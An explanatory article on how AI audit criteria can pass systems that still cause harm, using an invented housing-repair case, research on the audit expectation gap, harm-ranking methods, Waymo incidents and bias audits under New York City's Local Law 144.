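# AI audit criteria and real harm: finding, diagnosing and closing the gaps

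## What audit criteria are and what a pass claims

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated requirements called audit criteria. Companies use audits to improve products, show that they comply with a law or earn a certificate, and outsiders use them to contest a company's claims. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) traces the criteria to ethical principles, standards bodies, regulations and other social norms. The criteria determine what the auditor has to look for, so a system can meet all of them and still hurt people in a way they leave out. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that outside assessment of AI could easily "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" if policymakers design it badly.

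### One small audit

One invented case illustrates most of the vocabulary. A housing association uses software to sort its tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. Its insurer wants an audit, so the association hires an outside auditor.

The *subject* is the sorting software. The *scope* is the systems, uses, risks and period that the audit examines, in this case requests that tenants sent through the website between January and June. The two *criteria* are these: the software must mark every report of a gas smell or a broken boiler as urgent, and a named manager must review its mistakes each month. For *evidence*, the auditor samples 300 requests, compares each with the software's decision, and collects the minutes of the monthly reviews. The *findings* are the results of those checks. The sample contained 40 gas and boiler reports, the software marked all 40 as urgent, and the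 minutes record six reviews. The *conclusion* is the auditor's overall judgement, here that the association met both criteria. A conclusion that reports no serious failure, like this one, is a *clean result*, or a pass.

A conclusion also has a *level of assurance*. The usual reference is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. It defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a serious failure. Neither level is a guarantee, because audit evidence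 is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", according to the standard.

The IAASB defines that risk as the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that contains a material misstatement, and it defines a misstatement as a departure from proper measurement in accordance with the criteria. If the software files reports of black mould as routine and a child in one of the flats becomes seriously ill, the pass is still correct, because no criterion mentions mould and so there is no misstatement. Paying for reasonable instead of limited assurance would have produced more evidence about gas, boilers and monthly meetings, but not about mould.

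### Auditing a process and testing behaviour

The housing case has two kinds of criteria. The rule on gas and boilers covers the software's behaviour, which the auditor tests by comparing inputs with outputs. Monthly reviews are a management process, so the auditor checks that rule by reading minutes and talking to the manager. Diakopoulos similarly distinguishes audits of the governance around a system, audits of the AI model itself and audits of the product in which people encounter it.

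Software can pass a criterion about process while behaving in almost any way. As long as the manager held the meetings, the six sets of minutes look the same whether the software misfiles one gas report in a thousand or one in five. The manager can review only the mistakes that staff noticed and recorded, and staff may take a misfiled request for an ordinary slow repair. The criterion also doesn't require anyone to fix the problems found in a review.

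Process evidence still has some value, mainly for the future. A behaviour test covers only the version the auditor tested and the requests the auditor sampled, while a working review gives the association a chance to notice when the next update breaks something. But finding out how often the software misfiles gas reports requires a test that measures this directly.

### What makes criteria suitable

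An auditor working under the international standard cannot accept just any criteria the client proposes. The IAASB requires criteria to have five qualities, and the housing case can serve as an example of criteria that lack them.

| Quality | What suitable criteria do | A failure in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | They produce information that helps the intended users decide | A rule that the software must answer within two seconds, which tells the insurer nothing about injuries |
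| Completeness | They omit no relevant factor that could reasonably affect those users' decisions | A set of rules on gas and boilers that leaves out mould |
| Reliability | They let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Staff must correct mistakes promptly", which one auditor reads as a day and another as a month |
| Neutrality | They produce information free from bias | Rules that cover only the kinds of request the software handles best |
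| Understandability | They produce information that the intended users can understand | A pass mark in a statistical score that the insurer cannot interpret |

Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria, and the intended users must be able to see the criteria. The auditor must check all this before accepting the job. If the criteria fall short and nobody will change them, the auditor must decline unless the law requires the audit, in which case the report must not cite the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

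When audit criteria let a harm through, the quality they lack is completeness, which the IAASB defines more narrowly than everyday usage does. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing relevant that might reasonably affect a decision by the intended users, who are the people or organisations the auditor expects to use the report. In the housing case, those are the insurer and the association's board. A tenant who never sees the report makes no decisions based on it, so the tenant's interests count only where they affect the insurer's or the board's. Perhaps that is enough here, since an insurer that may have to pay for a child's illness will want to know about mould. It is less likely to be enough when a harm is small for each of many people who never learn which system caused it, because the report's users then face no bill or lawsuit.

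ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, instead considers criteria complete enough when they omit no relevant factor that could affect the auditor's conclusions. Completeness then depends on how the conclusion is worded. Criteria that leave out mould are complete if the conclusion is "the software marks gas and boiler reports as urgent", which mould cannot affect, but incomplete if it is "the software sorts repairs safely", which mould can affect.

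Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the IAASB lets an auditor examine that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. In the standard's example, a company wants a report on some programmes with good environmental outcomes. The auditor may need to consider whether the company also runs more significant programmes with worse outcomes that it does not report. Incomplete criteria can therefore be handled honestly by adding criteria or by claiming less, but claiming less does not help the tenant with mould.

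The standard presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, though it also warns that criteria for reporting to a regulator may not suit a wider group of users. An AI audit that takes its criteria from a statute therefore benefits from this presumption unless someone notices a reason to doubt the criteria.

The accountants' test is based on the decisions of a report's readers, so judging an audit from the perspective of the people at risk requires a different measure. *Exposure* is the harm a person or organisation could suffer from a system, weighted by likelihood and severity. *Coverage* is the share of that exposure that the criteria require the auditor to test. The *stakeholders* whose exposure counts are everyone who relies on the audit or bears the system's consequences, including tenants who never chose the software. If mould made up 40% of the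 tenants' exposure and the criteria left it out, coverage could not exceed 60%, however well the auditor worked.

### The criterion audit

AI auditing has no settled counterpart to these rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) tries to supply one. All six authors have ties to BABL AI, an auditing firm, and they had already carried out audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. Their "criterion audit" is an independent outside evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. They model it on financial auditing and point to the same five qualities of suitable criteria.

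Each criterion must be a "verifiable or observable" condition, and a system passes only if it satisfies all of them. The wording must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence available during the audit. "The company has disclosed how often the tool selects members of each group" meets this requirement, but "The tool is fair" does not. Lam and colleagues also want the criteria to be standardised and public, the auditors to have accredited training, and at least part of the results to be published.

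The work runs in five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms a first view on each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
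5. The system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

In this sequence, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, as opposed to direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests. They grant that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, but they prefer verification because it is more efficient for large audits and because auditors may not be critical enough of their own tests.

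Their criteria combine the two kinds from the housing case. Of the fourteen they wrote for New York's law, eight concern a statistical comparison between groups of candidates, three governance, and three the company's own risk assessment. This combination can catch problems that a purely statistical audit would miss. For example, a risk assessment might show that recruiters are far more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results, and the auditor would then have to ask whether the statistics account for page order. But the company writes the risk assessment, and the criteria require it to cover only risks related to bias.

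Requiring criteria to be verifiable also limits which harms they can cover, because an auditor can only check conditions that leave a record or a measurable output, and some harms leave neither. Diakopoulos notes that some effects become visible only over a long period, and quotes Birhane and colleagues' point that some societal impacts are "not amenable to audits". A rule to mark mould reports as urgent would be as easy to check as the rule on gas, but it is much harder to write a checkable rule about tenants who have stopped reporting faults because nobody came last time. Those tenants may be living with the worst damage. A framework that derives its criteria from a law will also tend to leave out whatever the law left out.

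### The expectation gap

Many people believe an audit assures more than it does. Accountants have discussed this difference, called the expectation gap, since the 1970s. Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, repeat Tweedie's description of the public as wanting auditors to be a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station for insolvency and a safety net. Quick's review of 88 articles, *The audit expectation gap* (2020), gives examples of the gap. In 1994, Epstein and Geiger found that 71% of the American investors they surveyed wanted absolute assurance that accounts were free of material misstatement through fraud. Bedard and colleagues found in 2012 that many investors thought auditors had checked information outside the financial statements, when they had not.

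The most useful analysis for present purposes is Brenda Porter's, from 1993. Porter took the distance between what society expects of auditors and what society thinks they deliver, and divided it into three parts:

- *Unreasonable expectations* are demands that no auditor could reasonably meet, such as a guarantee that no tenant will ever fall ill.
- *Deficient standards* are duties that society can reasonably expect but that the rules do not impose, such as a check on mould reports.
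- *Deficient performance* is a perceived failure to carry out existing duties, such as a careless check on gas reports.

Porter asked people in New Zealand about 30 possible duties of auditors. The respondents included auditors, company officers, analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the public. According to Quick's summary, deficient standards accounted for 50% of the gap, unreasonable expectations for 34% and deficient performance for 16%.

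The order shifted in later repeats, which Quick also summarises. Porter and Gowthorpe compared Britain with New Zealand in 1999, using 51 duties. The gap was similar in size in both countries, but it came mainly from unreasonable expectations in Britain and from deficient standards in New Zealand. Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville returned to both countries with 55 duties, in studies published in 2009 and 2012. By then the British gap had narrowed substantially, while New Zealand's had widened slightly and was 40% wider than Britain's. Deficient standards and unreasonable expectations still contributed most.

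These figures are shares of disappointment with financial auditors, not measures of how often audits fail or how much harm follows. They also depend on which duties the researchers listed and where they drew the line between reasonable and unreasonable, so the 50% should not serve as an estimate for AI. Porter's result does show that a complaint about auditors can really be a complaint about the rules they follow.

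The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the public misunderstands audits, teaching should help, and to some extent it does. Pierce and Kilcommins questioned 428 Dublin students at the start of an academic year and 390 near its end, and misunderstanding of the rules fell significantly only among those who had studied auditing. ACCA, an international accountancy body, expects that without better knowledge, the public will press for changes to parts of the audit that already work. But teaching cannot give auditors a duty they lack, and Sikka and colleagues objected in 1992 that education lets the profession narrow the gap on its own terms. In a 1991 British experiment that Quick describes, a fuller audit report even raised readers' expectations about matters it did not address. ACCA sees no sign that the gap has narrowed since the term appeared, partly because expectations can grow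 along with what auditors are able to do. This seems to conflict with the British surveys, though the disagreement is probably as much about what to measure as about the trend.

### Three causes of failure after a clean result

When an AI system causes harm after passing an audit, the cause may be deficient performance by the auditor or deficient standards, the two problems Porter describes in financial auditing. The system may also have changed since the audit, which matters less for financial accounts because they cover a year that has already closed.

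- A *missed finding* is a fault that existed at the time of the audit, that the criteria called for testing, and that the auditor did not detect, as when the software was already misfiling some gas reports and the auditor overlooked them.
- *Stale evidence* was accurate when the auditor gathered it but no longer describes the system in use, as when the supplier changed the software in July and it began to file boiler reports as routine.
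- *Incomplete criteria* do not require any test for the harm that occurred, as with the mould.

A failure can have more than one of these causes, and telling them apart requires the auditor's working papers, a record of changes to the system and the exact wording of the criteria.

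## List the harms people face and weigh them

Working out an audit's coverage requires an estimate of the whole exposure, which starts as a list of harms. Whoever makes the list should do so before reading the standard, because otherwise they tend to copy its headings. Someone who has just read a rule about gas and boilers will think of carbon monoxide and cold flats, and may never think of mould.

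It helps to start with people instead of software. The housing association can write down everyone a repair decision could affect: tenants, their children, neighbours, repair staff, the board and the insurer. It can then follow a request from the website to the finished repair and ask what happens to each of those people if the software is wrong, slow or out of service, and also if it works as its makers intended.

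The last case is easy to skip. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs, but less had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Black patients were therefore much sicker than white patients with the same score. According to the 2019 study that found this, a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it.

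### Six sources and their gaps

*Incident databases* collect public reports of AI failures. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them. The AI Incident Database covers a wide range of failures but does not systematically record whom they harmed. The OECD's monitor does, but it uses software to extract the details from news articles, and the results are inconsistent when an incident is complicated or got little coverage. A repair-sorting tool at one housing association will rarely make the news, so these databases will probably miss its failures.

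*Complaints* come from people who know that something went wrong, know whom to tell and think complaining is worth the trouble. A tenant who waits three weeks for a mould repair may blame the contractor, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software played any part. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the AI auditing field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), an internal audit lead at a social media company said that setting up a complaints channel does not guarantee that people will use it.

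*Lawsuits* can produce detailed evidence, but only about harms that the law recognises and that justify a lawyer's fee. The Database of AI Litigation at George Washington University focuses on the legal questions in each case, and Vei and colleagues found that it does not systematically document who suffered the effects. The law also influences what auditors look for. In the 2022 survey, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected classes that more than half of the auditors said they considered.

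*Insurance claims* put a price on harm, which few other sources do. But they record only losses that a policy covers, so they leave out losses below the excess, losses the insurer excludes, and harm to people who have no claim against the policyholder. A new kind of system may also have almost no claims history.

*Interviews with affected people* can uncover harms that leave no record, such as damage in the flats of tenants who have stopped reporting faults. They work badly for harms people cannot see, like a job advert the software never showed them, and for events so rare that none of the interviewees has experienced one. Interviewers may also find it hardest to recruit the people who have the most to tell them.

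In *expert hazard analysis*, specialists work through the ways a system could fail and trace the consequences. The analysis can include harms that have never happened, so it is essential for new systems, but it is limited by what the experts know about other people's lives. A gas engineer will think of leaks but may not know that tenants behind on their rent avoid contacting the landlord. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that expert audits often miss problems that users readily notice once a system is in use.

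Auditors have few tools for this stage. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits, and only 45 help with discovering harms. These include incident databases, hotlines and community education.

### Reporting bias and rare harms

Reporting bias arises when some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose the association's log contains 30 complaints about misfiled gas reports and six about misfiled mould reports. If tenants complain about 60% of the gas errors but only 3% of the mould errors, there were actually 50 gas errors and 200 mould errors. Mould errors are then four times as common as gas errors, even though the log contains five times as many complaints about gas.

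The association needs to estimate how often people report each harm. For mould, it could inspect a random sample of flats and check how many of the problems found there led to a complaint. Collecting more years of complaints would not help, because the same bias would affect every year.

Even accurate records may give you almost no information about rare, severe harms. Suppose the software receives 1,000 gas reports a year and misfiles 1% of them, and an engineer estimates that one misfiled leak in 250 will cause an explosion before anyone deals with it. The expected rate is 0.04 explosions a year, or one every 25 years. At that rate, the association has about an 82% chance of seeing no explosion in a given five-year period, so five years without one are only weak evidence that the engineer is wrong.

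The engineer's figure could easily be off by a factor of ten. But breaking the estimate into steps lets an auditor measure the 1% directly, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in one number that other engineers can dispute. Several experts should give their figures separately before discussing them, and the list should show the range as well as the middle value.

### Ranking harms with AI Harmonics

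AI Harmonics is an attempt to rank harms from incident data without putting exact numbers on severity. Vei and colleagues used the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. In March and April 2024, invited experts reviewed incidents and produced 816 annotations, sometimes several for one incident. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group of people affected.

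The method has three steps:

1. Rank the nine groups in the data by severity. The paper's order, from least to most severe, is artists and content creators, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the public sector, and the general public.
2. For each type of harm, calculate the share of annotations that name each group.
3. Plot the cumulative share against the rank and measure the area under the curve. This area is the score, called AIH.

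With straight lines between the plotted points, the area simplifies to

AIH = (*r* − ½) / *M*

where *r* is the average rank of the groups harmed and *M* is the number of groups. The score for political and economic harm, 0.85, corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9.

| Type of harm | AIH with the paper's order | Lowest and highest AIH under any order |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
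| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 to 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. That conclusion is hard to draw from their scores, because the severity ranking is based on which group was harmed, not on what happened to it. A worker's death counts as 5, while a false rumour that briefly misleads the general public counts as 9. The score also doesn't reflect how common a type of harm is. The human rights and civil liberties category had the largest counts in the data, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users,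 yet it comes near the bottom of the table.

The AIH formula gives a score of 0.5 both to a type of harm that affects only workers, the middle group, and to one that affects all nine groups equally. It therefore doesn't measure how concentrated harm is, although the paper also describes it that way.

Vei and colleagues tested how stable the ranking of harms is. They swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, and the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.97 or higher. They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the top and bottom of the ranking stayed stable. These tests cover noise and small disagreements. The last column of the table gives an idea of how far the scores could move under a larger disagreement, such as putting vulnerable groups at the top and the government at the bottom.

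The paper presents its order as an example and invites users to supply their own. Doing so is probably the best use of the method, because people who cannot agree whether an illness is three or ten times as bad as a lost month's rent can often agree which is worse. The housing association could run the calculation once with the tenants' order and once with the insurer's, and see where the results differ. The association should rank the harms themselves, which the method also allows.

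### Asking the people affected

Auditors have long said that affected people should take part in audits, but there is much less evidence that they do. For the 2022 survey, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing. They received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Of the 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 (41%) said it was critical to involve those most at risk of harm. Only two (4%) linked to documentation that showed such involvement.

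The 4% is a minimum, since some auditors had signed confidentiality agreements and few shared any documentation, but other answers support the same conclusion. Thirty-five per cent of the auditors either did not know about harm incident reporting or did not include it in their audits. Among 43 who described their unmet needs, 42% lacked access to reports of harm after deployment and 35% lacked access to people who had dealt with the system. The survey is four years old, so the figures describe an early stage of the field, and most respondents were in the US.

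Jackson and colleagues tested what members of the public can contribute. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had each of them assess up to three of 13 government decision systems. The systems included tools for allocating housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students. Participants first passed a short quiz on AI bias and saw a worked example about a fictional social worker. They then rated how risky a mistake would be, picked the groups it might hurt and said which group the developers should focus on most.

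Their risk ratings varied sensibly. On a five-point scale, immigration fraud detection averaged 4.33 and renewable energy optimisation 3.20. Ratings also rose with the researchers' severity scores, but only slightly.

Naming the people at risk was harder. In 81.5% of responses, participants picked at least one group that the researchers had listed for that system, but on average they matched only 51.6% of the listed groups. They rarely missed race or national origin. They picked gender in half of the cases where the researchers had listed it, age in 43% and parental status in 29%.

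Participants also flagged veterans and parents as being at risk relatively more often than they chose them as a priority for developers, while socioeconomic status showed the reverse pattern. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may recognise a vulnerable group without knowing how to turn that into a design choice. The evidence is thin because none of the reported deviations reaches the size statisticians usually treat as notable, and some divergence is likely anyway when one question allows many answers and the other asks for the most important.

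The participants were also online workers, not people whose housing or benefits depended on these systems, and Eric's example may have steered them towards social inequality. The researchers' list is also an imperfect standard for judging the participants' answers. Participants sometimes picked veterans or sexual minorities, whom the researchers had not listed for any system, and a few of those picks could be groups the list should have included.

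Someone building a list of harms should ask several people separately, combine their answers, and deliberately recruit from groups that others overlook. If most people forget to consider parents, asking two parents will help more than asking ten more people at random.

### Whose risk counts

Even when the list is complete, people may disagree about which harms matter most. An employer that buys a tool to screen job applications, for example, worries about losing good candidates and being sued. An insurer worries about large claims, especially if one fault could trigger many at once. A regulator looks for breaches of the law and for patterns across employers. A rejected applicant has lost a chance at a wage, perhaps at every company that uses the same tool.

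Some of these differences arise because a system shifts burdens from one party to another. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an organisation can save money on administration while applicants, patients or benefit claimants have to gather documents, wait and appeal. They want auditors to treat those burdens as part of the system's performance. A list with one combined score for each harm would hide them, because the organisation's savings could cancel out the applicants' losses.

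It is better to give each affected party its own row and let it rank the harms. A harm that any one party ranks at the top should get a closer look, even if its average rank is low. Someone still has to decide which harms an audit must cover, and Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors should not decide this in place of legislators, courts or affected communities.

In September 2026, for example, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The data covered 271 million driverless miles, and the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent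 research body, had counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a similar reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also cited similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in its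 other markets too, but kept driving on California's city streets.

Both the crash figures and the department's concern can be right. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody doesn't add to the crash count, even if it nearly hit a worker. Crash rates also average over every kind of road and road user, and road workers account for a tiny part of the miles. Results differ widely even between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Passengers choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi can reasonably rely on the overall rate, but someone repairing a freeway at night needs to know how often cars enter the closure. The overall rate doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers on that.

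A list of harms should therefore have separate rows for "injury in a crash" and "a car enters a closure where people are working", which put different people at risk. An audit with criteria only for the overall crash rate would have missed the problem that led to the ban.

### A template

The table below uses invented entries for the housing association. Likelihood should be a rate where someone can estimate one, and severity can be a plain description or a rank. The source column shows where the estimate came from, so readers can allow for that source's gaps. Confidence refers to the estimate, not the importance of the harm.

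| Harm | Who bears it | Likelihood | Severity | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion after the software files a gas leak as routine | Tenants and neighbours | About one in 25 years; range 2.5 to 250 | Death | Engineers' estimates | Low |
| Illness after the software files mould as routine | Tenants, especially young children | Several households a year | Serious, sometimes lasting | Flat inspections and interviews | Medium |
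| Days without heating after a misfiled boiler report | Tenants, especially older people | About 20 households a year | Moderate; serious in winter | Repair records | High |
| Tenants give up reporting faults | Tenants whom the association has let down before | Unknown | Minor to serious | Interviews | Low |
| Time spent chasing a wrong decision | Tenants | Weekly | Minor each time | Call logs | Medium |
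| Compensation claim | The association and its insurer | One every few years | Financial | Claims history | Medium |

A severe harm with low confidence should stay on the list and be first in line for further research. Deleting it for lack of a good number would treat its likelihood as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough one. The association should date the finished list and save a copy before anyone opens the standard. Harms can be added later if each addition is dated, so that readers can see which harms came from the people at risk and which came from the standard.

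## Compare the criteria with the harms in hiring audits

Anyone with a dated list of harms can open the standard and compare the two in a *coverage table*. Each harm gets a row, each criterion gets a column, and each cell gets one of three marks:

- *Tested* means that the criterion requires the auditor to measure this harm.
- *Partly tested* means that the criterion would reveal only some cases of the harm, or lets the auditor leave it out.
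- *Untested* means that an auditor could apply the criterion perfectly and learn nothing about the harm.

The marks depend only on what the criteria require. Extra work by one auditor doesn't change them, because the next auditor may not do it.

Hiring software makes a good first case because New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prescribes a calculation for bias audits and requires employers to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

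### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs or decide promotions in the city. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official summary from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, they may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

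Much hiring software falls outside the law, because a tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, the department's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit. The vendor has no duty to have the software audited.

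The auditor's main task is to calculate the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For tools that only produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. They may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They can use records of real applicants, including records pooled from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, they can use test data. They must report how many applicants they left out because the applicant's sex or race was unknown. *From Transparency to Accountability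 and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave many other decisions to the auditor, such as how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. An auditor can also exclude some periods of past data, as long as the report discloses it.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws continue to apply.

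Some auditors add their own verdict. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe one who declared that tools had "passed" even when data on sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### A large age gap behind a perfect ratio

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and moves 200 forward. The figures are invented.

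| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Under 40 | 600 | 168 | 28% | 1.00 | No |
| 40 or over | 400 | 32 | 8% | 0.29 | No |

The sex ratio is 1.0. The age ratio is 0.08 / 0.28, or 0.29, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it. If the tool had selected older applicants at the same rate as younger ones, 112 of them would have moved forward instead of 32. The auditor can comply fully with the law without publishing anything about that difference of 80 people.

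A ratio of 0.29 is so far below 0.8 that the employer should have to explain it. It doesn't prove discrimination, because the two age groups may differ in ways that matter for the job.

The law doesn't require a ratio for disability either, and it would be harder to calculate. Many applicants won't disclose a disability, and US law limits what employers may ask about it before making an offer. An average over all disabled applicants could also hide differences between disabilities. A timed video interview may shut out someone with a stammer but cause no trouble for someone who uses a wheelchair. It would probably be more useful to have people with different disabilities try the tool and see where they get stuck.

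The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool predicts job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless for choosing staff. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, so the ratios in those audits give no information about how the tool treats people. Predictive power also matters for fairness, because under federal law a selection method with a ratio below 0.8 often needs additional justification.

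### The coverage table for Local Law 144

The columns below are the three sets of ratios the law requires. The table leaves out publication and notices to candidates because they inform people without testing anything.

| Harm to applicants | Ratio by sex | Ratio by race or ethnicity | Ratio by sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool selects women or men less often | Tested | Untested | Partly tested |
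| The tool selects a larger racial or ethnic group less often | Untested | Tested | Partly tested |
| The tool selects women of one ethnic group less often | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested |
| The tool selects a group with under 2% of the data less often | Untested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
| The employer's cut-off score shuts out one sex or ethnic group | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested |
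| The tool selects people aged 40 or over less often | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The tool shuts out disabled people | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The tool rejects people who would do the job well | Untested | Untested | Untested |

A row counts as tested if any cell in it is marked as tested. Every cell in the last three rows is marked "untested", so those rows are gaps in the criteria.

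The audit only partly tests for the harm in the row on cut-off scores, because it compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose half of the men and half of the women do, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, which includes 8% of the men but 2% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

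Calculating coverage from the table requires weighting each row by its share of the applicants' exposure, which comes from the list of harms. If the tested rows carry 45% of that exposure, the partly tested rows 15% and the untested rows 40%, coverage is between 45% and 60%. Counting rows instead would be unreliable, because someone could split the first row into ten and make the table look much better without testing anything new.

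### How the choice of groups affects the findings

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex together, so all 116 audits would have satisfied the rule if the law had required only the ratio by sex.

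Wright and colleagues had found far fewer low ratios in 13 distinct reports from 2023, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share above 0.8, but nine of 386 would leave about 98%.) Much of the contrast with the 53% comes from counting ratios instead of audits. The reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have come from anywhere between one and nine reports.

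The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). In the example above, the tool selected 100 of 500 women. If another 150 applicants did not give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 100 / 650, or 15.4%. With the men's rate still at 20%, the sex ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.77.

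By this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot for ratios that employers publish without a range.

Auditors often leave small groups out of the results. In the 2023 reports, they used the 2% rule to leave out 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The rule makes statistical sense because one extra hire can greatly change a tiny group's ratio. But a group that is small at every employer never gets a result, even if the tool treats it badly everywhere. Pooling applicants from many employers could solve this by making the group large enough to measure.

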